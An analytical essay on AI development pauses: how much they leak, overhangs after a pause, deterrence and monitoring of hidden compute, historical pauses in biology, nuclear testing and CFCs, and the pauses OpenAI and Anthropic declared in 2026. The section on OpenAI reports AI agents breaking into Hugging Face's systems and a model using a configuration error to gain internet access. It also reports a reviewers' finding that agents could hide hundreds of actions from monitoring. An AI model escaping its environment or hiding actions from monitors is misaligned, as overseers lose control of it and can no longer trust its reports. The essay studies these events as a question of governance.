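Suppose all American developers stop training for 12 months and Chinese developers do not. If Chinese developers keep their present pace, they will end the year about 5.5 months ahead of where the Americans stopped. If they lose all the benefit of following the Americans and end up where their own chips would have taken them, they will be about 1.5 months behind that point. The actual result should fall between these two, because they could keep learning from existing American models for a while. A six-month pause would preserve the American lead in either case, though perhaps only barely.

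ChinaTalk studied two scenarios, neither of which is a complete stop. The first limits the resources American developers can use, such as compute. ChinaTalk concludes that this would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it, since each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last. At the growth rates above, halving the Americans' compute would reduce a 13-month lead to about 10 months. In the second scenario, developers keep training but wait longer to release each model. A six-month delay would also deprive Chinese developers of about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

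These estimates have several weak points:

- Release dates may understate the lead, because American developers often use new models internally for months. ChinaTalk would add about two months for this, which would put Chinese developers about 9 months behind, or 15–16 without American work to follow.
- The evidence on how much distillation helps is scarce. The Institute for Progress relied partly on the experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model.
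- Distillation is only one way to follow. Chinese developers can also read published research, copy proven methods and buy training data more cheaply a few months later. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that they gain more than 6.5 months.
- An average can hide large differences between skills. ChinaTalk thinks that Chinese developers are closest in software engineering, which matters most for building the next model.

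American developers are also making distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, the American lead should grow and leave more time for a pause. But Chinese developers would then depend less on American models, so an American pause would slow them less.

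The type of danger determines whether the lost lead matters more than the delay. In the 12-month example, the best model in the world at the end of the year would be 6.5 months less advanced than without the pause, even if Chinese developers kept their full pace. The pause therefore still delays the danger if the technology is dangerous whoever builds it, but it makes things worse if the main danger is that a hostile government will have the best models.

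A company that pauses alone has less time, because its closest competitors are usually other American companies. In autumn 2026, Google kept releasing models while Anthropic delayed some of its training. This timing does not show that the delay caused the releases, because a large model takes months to train and test, and one released a few weeks after a competitor stops must have been started earlier. At most, the delay could have led Google to release its models sooner.

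Better evidence of displacement would be an internal plan showing that Google had enlarged a training run after Anthropic's announcement, or that it had taken over chips Anthropic had given up. Any such effect would show up in Google's models months later. Customers could switch from Anthropic to Google sooner, but that would move revenue and inference, not training.

### Does progress jump when a pause ends?

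Critics of a pause also argue that developers would keep buying chips and researchers would keep finding better methods while it lasted, so developers could use all the new chips and methods at once when it ended. This stored capacity is called an overhang.

The size of the jump would depend on what accumulates. The table applies the same growth rates to a 12-month pause and again measures progress in adjusted compute.

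| What accumulates during the pause | Possible jump in adjusted compute | Behind the old path |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and better methods | 12-fold | 0 months |
| Chips only | 4-fold | 5 months |
| Better methods only | 3-fold | 7 months |
| Better methods at half the usual rate | 1.7-fold | 9 months |
| Nothing | None | 12 months |

Even in the top row, developers only return to the path they were on, and the harm comes from getting there in one step. Without a pause, they might have released a model every three months, each with about 1.9 times the adjusted compute of the last, and testers could have learned from each one. With a full overhang, testers would instead face a single model with 12 times the adjusted compute of the one before it.

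Chips are most likely to accumulate if the pause does not restrict inference. Developers could then keep buying chips to serve customers and switch them to training as soon as the pause ends. If investors expected a long pause, they might pay for fewer chips. Methods should improve more slowly than usual without large training runs to test them. The jump in capabilities after the pause would take time, since a large run lasts for months.

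After Israel's settlement freeze, builders made up only about 1,000 of the 1,600 missed housing starts in ten months. Housing is an imperfect comparison, because builders can't stockpile labour the way an AI developer can stockpile chips.

The overhang argument, that developers would return to their old path as soon as a pause ends, also weakens the worry that a pause would lose them their lead. Developers who caught up that quickly would also regain their lead over rivals who had kept a steady pace. If they caught up more slowly, they could lose some of that lead, but the overhang would be smaller than critics fear.

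Drafters could reduce the jump by ending a pause in stages. If they let developers double their adjusted compute every three months, it could grow 16-fold a year, slightly faster than the old pace of 12-fold. A developer that came out of the pause a year behind would then take more than eight years to catch up. But authorities can measure actual compute far more easily than improvements in methods. If they limited only actual compute, developers could still use a year's worth of better methods in their first run.

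## Monitoring and enforcement

Much of the leakage described so far was lawful, so inspectors could not have stopped it. But how much banned activity continues in secret depends on the chance of getting caught and the penalty.

### When breaking a pause pays

A firm that cares only about money will comply with a pause if

probability of detection × penalty > gain from the violation

Suppose a firm with annual turnover of $50 billion could gain $300 million by secretly training a model during a pause. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion, so cheating would lose money on average if the chance of detection was above 20% (300 ÷ 1,500). A fine of $1 million would never deter this firm, because it would still gain $299 million even if it was caught.

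Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, and New York's amended RAISE Act allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU figure is the maximum fine. If the Commission imposed a tenth of it, the firm in the example would pay $150 million and keep $150 million in profit. But the Commission can also require a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market, which could cost far more than the fine.

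The American penalties are small because the duties they enforce are cheap to meet. If a company saves $300,000 by skipping a safety report, a $1 million fine is enough to deter it if the chance of detection is above 30%. A pause would need much larger penalties, because a company that cheated would gain the value of a whole model.

Taking away the firm's gain also lowers the detection rate needed for deterrence. If the authorities fined the firm and made it delete the model before the model earned anything, the 3% fine would deter at a detection rate of 300 ÷ 1,800, or 17%. With the $1 million fine, the rate would still have to exceed 99.7%.

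A violation is more likely to be detected the longer it lasts and the more people know about it. If inspectors have a 4% chance each month of finding a secret training run, they have a 22% chance of finding a six-month run and a 12% chance of finding a three-month run. The 3% fine would deter the longer run but not the shorter one. If 200 employees know about the run and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there is a 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%, chance that at least one will. The real figure would be lower, because a company would choose people it trusted and they would influence one another's decisions about whether to report.

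### Scientists who paused their own work

Two pauses in biology seem to have held without fines or inspectors. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources). One kind could give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. A conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the moratorium with graded safety rules in February 1975. Berg later wrote that scientists had universally observed the moratorium.

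In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that might help H5N1 bird flu spread among mammals. Two teams had caused an outcry by making versions of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets. The researchers extended the pause until January 2013, and no breach of it is known. Unlike with the gain-of-function funding pause of 2014, the researchers it restricted wrote it themselves, so they had less reason to argue about what it covered.

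The deterrence condition helps to explain why both pauses held. Scientists gain from an experiment mainly by publishing it, so a secret one was worth very little to them. Publishing would have revealed the breach to every colleague, journal and funder. By contrast, an AI developer could train a model secretly and use it to write the company's own software without ever releasing the model.

Scientists also gave up little by complying. The 1974 moratorium lasted about seven months and left most gene-splicing research alone. The two ferret studies were finished before the 2012 pause began, and journals published both during the pause. Few laboratories could do either kind of work. Stanley Cohen of Stanford supplied other scientists with a piece of DNA that many of them needed for gene splicing, and he asked them to promise not to use it for certain risky experiments.

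Nobody was looking for secret experiments during the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA research, so the lack of known breaches does not prove there were none. A later episode suggests that researchers show less restraint when money is at stake. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing to clone the insulin gene, broke the rules that followed the moratorium by using a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified as safe. The team said it had destroyed the material, and the public learned of the breach months later.

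### The nuclear-test moratorium of 1958–61

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a ban. The pause lasted nearly three years without a treaty or inspectors, and there is no good evidence that any of the three secretly tested a full-sized weapon. France, which had not joined the pause, tested its first bomb in 1960.

The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961 and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest explosion anyone has ever set off. No treaty forbade this, and the United States had declared at the end of 1959 that it was free to resume its own tests. The Soviet Union must have spent months preparing, but other countries got almost no warning because instruments that detect explosions cannot detect preparations for them.

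The United States had meanwhile run about 35 very small "hydronuclear" experiments of its own in 1960 and 1961. Scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory ran them because they feared that an accident such as a fire or a plane crash could set off the ordinary explosives in certain weapons and start a nuclear explosion. The experiments used so little nuclear material that any chain reaction would barely start, and it would release far less energy than the ordinary explosives did. President Eisenhower approved the experiments on the understanding that they were not weapons tests, and the government kept them secret for decades.

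If the moratorium was meant to stop radioactive fallout and the development of new weapons, these experiments did little to undermine it. They mostly revealed safety problems in existing designs, and some of the repairs had to wait for full tests. But the United States decided alone and in secret that its experiments were exempt, and the Soviet Union could not have checked how small they were.

### Nuclear tests since the 1990s

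The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in 1990, the United States in 1992 and China, officially, in 1996. That year the United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has never come into force because it still needs ratification by several countries, including the United States and China. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The major powers have therefore relied on voluntary moratoria.

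Countries carried out about 2,000 nuclear tests from 1945 to 1996, or 40 a year, and only ten in the next 30 years. India and Pakistan carried out four of the ten, and North Korea carried out six. If testing would otherwise have continued at 40 a year, the leakage rate was below 1%. But the end of the Cold War and better computer simulations would have reduced testing anyway. If countries would otherwise have carried out only five tests a year, the leakage rate was about 7%.

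One reason for this success is that a full-sized test is very hard to hide. The treaty's monitoring network will eventually have 337 stations and laboratories, which monitor tremors, sound waves and radioactive material. Robert Floyd, head of the CTBTO, which runs the network, told Kommersant in November 2026 that more than 90% of it was ready. According to CTBTO (2026), the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the size of the Hiroshima bomb, and it detected all six North Korean tests. Another reason is that China would probably learn more than the United States from a general return to testing, because China has carried out fewer than 50 tests and the United States more than 1,000.

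The current disputes are over explosions too small for the network to identify. On 6 February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020 and of preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026) reports the further claim that China had muffled its explosions to hide them from seismic stations. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "outright lies", according to NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026).

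Later evidence did not settle the matter. A US official said the explosion had registered a magnitude of about 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. In a second statement, CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart that day, but could not tell what had caused them. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) points out that the coordinates are more than 100 kilometres from China's test site at Lop Nur. Ben Dando, a seismologist at the Norwegian monitoring centre NORSAR, told NPR (2026) that the wave pattern was consistent with an explosion, but he could neither confirm nor rule out a test because the signal was weak and came from a single station.

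A site visit might have provided an answer, but the treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force. Until then, inspectors can only rehearse, as about 250 experts did in Namibia in November 2026.

Governments may also disagree about what the treaty bans, because it does not define an explosion. The United States allows itself "subcritical" experiments, which do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction, and accuses Russia of going further. Russia has denied such accusations, according to TASS's *US Department of State claims that Russia, China conducted nuclear tests*. The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis told NPR that Russia and China might think the treaty permits very small chain reactions. If the current American standard had applied in 1960, some of the Los Alamos experiments would have violated it.

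Suspicion of small tests can damage the moratoria more than the tests themselves. President Trump called in 2025 for American testing to resume, and the official who accused China of testing suggested that the alleged tests were a reason. By October 2026 Washington had not made clear whether he meant nuclear explosions, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. A Russian diplomat said in November that Russia would respond in proportion if anyone tested (Comănescu, 2026, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*). Better instruments could reduce the suspicion. In September the US nuclear security agency set off a large chemical explosion underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests, according to NNSA (2026).

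### How air samples exposed illegal CFC-11

CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, destroys ozone. The Montreal Protocol required countries to stop producing it by 2010, apart from a few minor uses. The ban is permanent, unlike a pause, but the case shows how outsiders can detect secret production without visiting factories.

Scientists can work out worldwide emissions from the amount of the gas in the air:

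Emissions = amount destroyed + change in the amount in the air

In round numbers, the atmosphere held 5.3 million tonnes of CFC-11, and sunlight destroyed about 2% of it, or 100,000 tonnes, each year. If the amount in the air fell by only 45,000 tonnes in a year, 55,000 tonnes must have been emitted. Old foam and refrigerators release the gas for decades, so some emissions were expected, but those emissions should have been declining.

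In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 had fallen about half as fast since 2012 as in the decade before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, and concluded that someone was probably making the gas again.

In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China. They combined wind models with measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, which often receive air from there. The region's emissions had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. Most of the rise came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Scientists could not locate the rest of the global increase, partly because large parts of the world have no station close enough.

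In 2018 investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency reported that 18 Chinese foam companies had admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government then inspected foam factories, shut down illegal production sites and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 CFC-11 emissions from eastern China had returned to about their earlier level, and global emissions had fallen by about a quarter in a year.

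CFC-11 emissions peaked at more than 300,000 tonnes a year in the 1980s, so an extra 13,000 tonnes is a leakage rate of about 4%. The true rate is higher, because much of the illegal gas is still inside foam and will escape later.

Enforcement worked quickly once scientists had published the evidence, but they published it about six years after the increase began. A 12-month pause would have ended long before then. Winds also carried the evidence across the border, an advantage that monitors of AI would lack. A training run gives off only the heat of a building full of computers, which is less distinctive.

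### MIRI's proposed agreement

The most detailed plan for an international pause on AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that believes superhuman AI could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would enforce these limits:

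| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed |
| Keeping chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s together | Allowed only in registered, monitored facilities |

The ban would start below the amount of training compute that developers have already used. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on that scale. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four limit training compute, with limits ranging from MIRI's 10^24 FLOP to 10^27 FLOP.

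Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit on chips would not affect ordinary computer owners. At their rated speed of about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP but only a week to reach the approval threshold of 10^22. The limit on chips therefore does much more to prevent violations of the ban than violations of the approval requirement.

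To find existing chips, the coalition would combine sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence, electricity data and tips from whistleblowers. It would track new chips from the factory onward. At first, inspectors would need constant physical access to the chips, because the tools for checking their use remotely are not ready.

The agreement would also ban research into better training methods. Without this ban, Scher and colleagues argue, training would keep getting more efficient until even home computers could train dangerous models. They acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The banned research would also be hard to define, since the same discovery can make a model both more efficient to run and easier to train. Inspectors would interview researchers. Scher and colleagues expect only thousands or tens of thousands of people to have the necessary skills.

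Fines do not work well against governments, so the plan relies on other penalties. Another article by MIRI describes penalties that start with sanctions and escalate to cyberattacks, seizing or disabling hardware and, in extreme cases, destroying it. The coalition could demand an inspection within 24 hours, and a country that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters.

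These penalties would be much more credible against a small country than against the United States or China, which would lead the coalition. If one of those two cheated, the main penalty would be that the other also resumed training. That prospect deters cheating only if the other country finds out before the cheater gains a decisive lead.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet want such an agreement. They also list its drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, the risk that inspections would expose secrets, and powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They argue that the danger of superhuman AI outweighs these drawbacks, but this argument will not persuade anyone who thinks that danger is small or distant.

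### The memory limit added in 2026

MIRI later found a weakness in its definition of a chip cluster. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the definition covered chips used together over a network, so a large training run spread over many small sites was already forbidden. But each site could have been too small to require registration, and an inspector who found one would have had trouble proving that it was part of anything larger.

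The revised definition also requires registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if it is below the limit on computing power. MIRI estimates that with this change, a secret operation would cost nearly twice as much and need five times as many sites.

These estimates come from a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to much larger scales, and MIRI had not yet published the full research when it announced the change. Its claim that the new limit "closes" the loophole is too strong, since the operation would be harder but still possible. Doubling the cost might not stop a government. The larger number of sites probably matters more, because each one needs equipment, electricity and visits from technicians who might talk. If each site had an independent 0.1% chance of being discovered, the chance that at least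 one would be found would rise from 63% with 1,000 sites to 99% with 5,000.

The revision shows the value of searching for gaps before a rule takes effect. MIRI could change its draft with a blog post, but the same change to a signed treaty might require every government's consent. MIRI's plan would, however, let a technical body tighten limits immediately in an emergency, subject to a veto by the leading members.

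### How small a data centre can monitors find?

MIRI's limits apply to clusters of a few dozen chips, but outside observers can reliably find only much larger ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into three tasks: controlling known chips, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones. They conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail first as dangerous models come to require less compute.

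Data centres are estimated to become much harder to detect below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which use about 10 megawatts of power. Satellites can pick out a centre of that size because it needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. Smaller centres use the same kinds of cooling equipment as hospitals, hotels and offices. Electricity records have the same weakness, because a smaller centre's demand resembles that of many other businesses.

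The figure of 10,000 depends on several assumptions:

- Nobody is trying to hide the data centre. With active concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be difficult to hide.
- Satellites see no more than public research has shown. The figure rests mainly on one open-source program that identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better.
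- Only specialised AI chips matter. The analysis leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors.
- Law and politics do not get in the way. A country might refuse to share its electricity records or let surveillance aircraft into its airspace, for example.

Koopmanschap and Barten's summary, *Is a pause enforceable?*, concludes that a pause seems enforceable if a forbidden training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. But the number of chips a run needs also depends on how long the developer is willing to wait. At their rated speed, 10,000 H100s perform 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day and 10^26 in about four months. Satellites could therefore help enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP in a short pause, but they could do little to enforce MIRI's limit of 10^24.

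An agreement with a low limit would need a good inventory of chips. Researchers at Epoch AI traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the others could probably be traced too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is 5% of the total, but enough for about 100 data centres of 10,000 chips each.

New chips would be easier to monitor than existing ones. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips. Inspectors at a handful of factories could record every new chip, and the older, unrecorded chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

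More efficient training has the opposite effect. At the threefold yearly gain used earlier, a run that needs 100,000 H100s today will need 10,000 in about two years. This would have little effect on a pause of six months or a year, but a decade-long pause would need either much better detection or the kind of research ban that MIRI proposes.

Many of the necessary tools do not exist yet. The think tank IFP recommends that the US government help build a data centre whose use outsiders can fully verify, and that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign computing on their own. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose building limits into the chips themselves, so that a forbidden run would stop without an inspector having to intervene. They acknowledge that some of these mechanisms are not ready for use.

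### Why a pact between companies is hard to enforce

AI companies could agree to pause without waiting for governments. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits, perhaps including limits on training compute. He acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need government support or a waiver of antitrust law.

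The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that American courts could treat a pact to slow AI development as an agreement to restrict output, like an agreement among oil companies to pump less. If a court finds that an agreement's only purpose is to restrict output, the agreement is automatically illegal, probably even if the motive was good. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, the court weighs its benefits to competition against its harms.

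In 1978 a professional society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful. AI companies could argue that a pause is different because it might prevent a disaster affecting everyone, but they could not be sure of winning.

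This legal risk reverses the deterrence condition by making it riskier to keep the pact than to break it. Courts do not enforce illegal contracts, so a company that breaks the pact has little to fear from its partners, while one that keeps to it risks government prosecution and lawsuits from customers, who can claim three times their losses. Brazil's soy traders faced a similar problem when the competition authority objected to their joint purchasing rules.

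The companies would also struggle to check on one another. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions. To tell the difference, a company would have to see its rivals' records, which contain trade secrets and plans that competitors should not normally share. An outside inspector could keep those records confidential, but no public body yet has both the authority and the tools to inspect every company. Evaluators placed inside AI companies could do part of the job if they had enough access and could report their findings to the other members of the pact.

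Without checks on compliance, even a little mistrust can undermine a pause. Suppose five companies agree to pause, and each thinks any one of the others is 90% likely to comply. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all four others comply is only 0.9^4, or about 66%. A company willing to pause only if everyone else does might well abandon the pause.

Holland & Knight suggests that a court would view companies more favorably if they invested jointly in safety research while each decided its own pace of development. This could be useful, but it would not be a pause. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research projects partial protection, but it was not designed for agreements to do less research.

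Congress could pass an antitrust exemption for a pause with defined limits and an outside inspector. An exemption without an inspector would remove the legal risk but leave each company guessing what the others were doing. Congress could also order the pause, so that companies would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with their competitors. The government could then demand their records and set fines high enough to outweigh the gain from cheating.

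## The pauses AI developers declared between 2023 and 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their own work and decided alone when to resume. The pauses did not come from a law or an agreement between companies. To judge whether each pause leaked, it helps to ask what stopped, what continued, who decided when the pause ended, and who outside the company could check.

### The 2023 letter

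On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to pause training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if developers did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

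No leading developer announced a pause. Google said in May 2023 that it was training its next large model, Gemini, and Musk launched his own AI company in July. Because nobody adopted the proposed pause, its leakage can't be measured.

The pause requested in the letter would have been hard to apply. The letter included no way to measure "powerful", and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or training compute, so a competitor could not have known whether a planned run would exceed GPT-4's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. If so, OpenAI might have met the letter's main request without changing its plans.

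That September, Anthropic committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped this pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Four months later, it argued that developers should build a way to slow down or stop together if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

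### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. In response, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to execute code, then decided job by job what could resume.

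OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed two further pauses. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models "intended for deployment", and was holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, partly to test the safeguards. Many jobs involving Astra, a forthcoming model that OpenAI thought might be capable of very serious cyberattacks, also had to wait until engineers had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. Forkast reported that some lower-risk Astra training had already resumed.

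OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Neither pause covered releases, so the release did not breach them.

Both pauses had wording that a developer could exploit. "Intended for deployment" describes a purpose, so the same training would have been outside the pause if OpenAI had classed the model as experimental. Holding back only the largest run also let the second largest continue, and OpenAI gave no figure for what it counted as smaller-scale. There is no evidence that it used either gap, but it described the two-week stop in the past tense, so outsiders learned of it too late to look for breaches.

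The wider pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested its new defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October without internet access.

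OpenAI's pause was meant to strengthen the defences, so running agents to attack them isn't leakage, even though it looks like the kind of work the company had just paused.

Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the pause at 11 days, counting from the day of the incident. OpenAI had announced the wider pause by 25 September, so it lasted between 6 and 11 days.

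OpenAI had said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and it did not need anyone else's agreement. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an internal advisory group may review such decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. Anyone relying on its public statements would have thought the pause lasted at least twice as long as it did.

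METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI safety, had reviewed some of OpenAI's safeguards in a separate pilot earlier in the year. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Reuters reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. The pilot doesn't show that the September repairs failed, but the reviewers had to rely on OpenAI's word that it had fixed flaws it had previously missed.

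OpenAI says the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. In an essay of 30 November, it complained that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). OpenAI wants shared limits instead, perhaps based on perplexity.

### Anthropic's summer pause and the delayed training run

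Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in mid-August Anthropic was still saying its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its risk report were followed. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a simulated task that a model practises on, such as repairing a faulty program.

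The two statements are compatible because a developer can drop some exercises and continue others. If Anthropic replaced the paused environments with safer ones, it may have done as much training as before. That would defeat a pause meant to slow the growth of capabilities, but not one meant to stop models from doing harm during training.

By September, Anthropic also wanted to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that capabilities should improve more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He did not call this a pause, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe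 that AI could not be built safely. That promise has no written test for when it applies, unlike the pledge Anthropic dropped in February.

Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that no security incident caused Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety work is not far enough along by January. Small-scale research and development continues. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from its reinforcement-learning, pretraining and inference teams, and is moving more than 100 others.

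Anthropic also continued to release models, bringing out Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Reuters says that Anthropic had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models, but gives no dates for the pause, so the November releases don't show that Anthropic broke it.

At the growth rates used earlier (fourfold a year for compute and threefold for methods), adjusted compute grows by a third in six weeks. If the small-scale research improved methods at the full usual rate during the delay, the January run would start with better methods than the November run would have had, and the finished model would be a little over three weeks behind the original path instead of six. If Anthropic also made the run 17% larger, using chips that arrived in the meantime, the model would not be behind at all.

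Neither step would break Anthropic's promise, which was to start later, not to build a weaker model. Anthropic would still have had six more weeks to work on security and alignment, the stated purpose of the delay.

The table sets out each pause, including the 14-day wait that Anthropic announced on the same day as the delay.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Who decided when it ended | Who outside could check |
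|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter (proposed) | Nothing that developers announced | Training by all leading developers | Nobody | Nobody |
| OpenAI, two weeks in summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment | Other training | OpenAI | Nobody known |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | OpenAI | Nobody known |
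| OpenAI, September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use by the most capable models | Tests of the new defences, work on other models | OpenAI | Nobody known |
| Anthropic, several weeks in summer 2026 | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | Other environments | Anthropic | Nobody known |
| Anthropic, November 2026 to January 2027 or later | Pretraining of the next model | Small-scale research, use of existing models | Anthropic | METR, in part |
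| Anthropic, 14 days after training each new frontier model | Use of that model in capability research | Safety and security research, use of older models | Fixed in advance, though Anthropic may lengthen it | METR, in part |

### The 14-day wait

AI developers already use their models to help build the next ones, a process called recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks models may soon be able to build their successors without human involvement, and that letting them do so would be dangerous. As an experiment, Anthropic will therefore wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before applying it to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". During that time, Anthropic's staff can still use the model for safety and security research if the company has found it safe for internal use.

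The wait does not stop capability research for 14 days, because researchers can continue with the previous model. They lose only the extra help that the new one would have given:

Days of progress lost = length of wait × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)

Here the speed-up is how much faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. The speed-ups in this table are invented.

| Speed-up from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
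|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 1.5 times | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

METR's findings suggest that the last row is close to the most that a 14-day wait could set Anthropic back today. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help as without, and that gain comes from all the AI tools Anthropic's researchers use. A single new model would have to be as useful as all those tools combined to double the pace again.

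The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the wait hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond human control, so six waits would delay that by 84 days in total. He deliberately chose generous assumptions, including that no progress happens during each wait. If work continues with the older model, the total delay is only 14 days at the smallest speed-up in the table and 42 at the largest.

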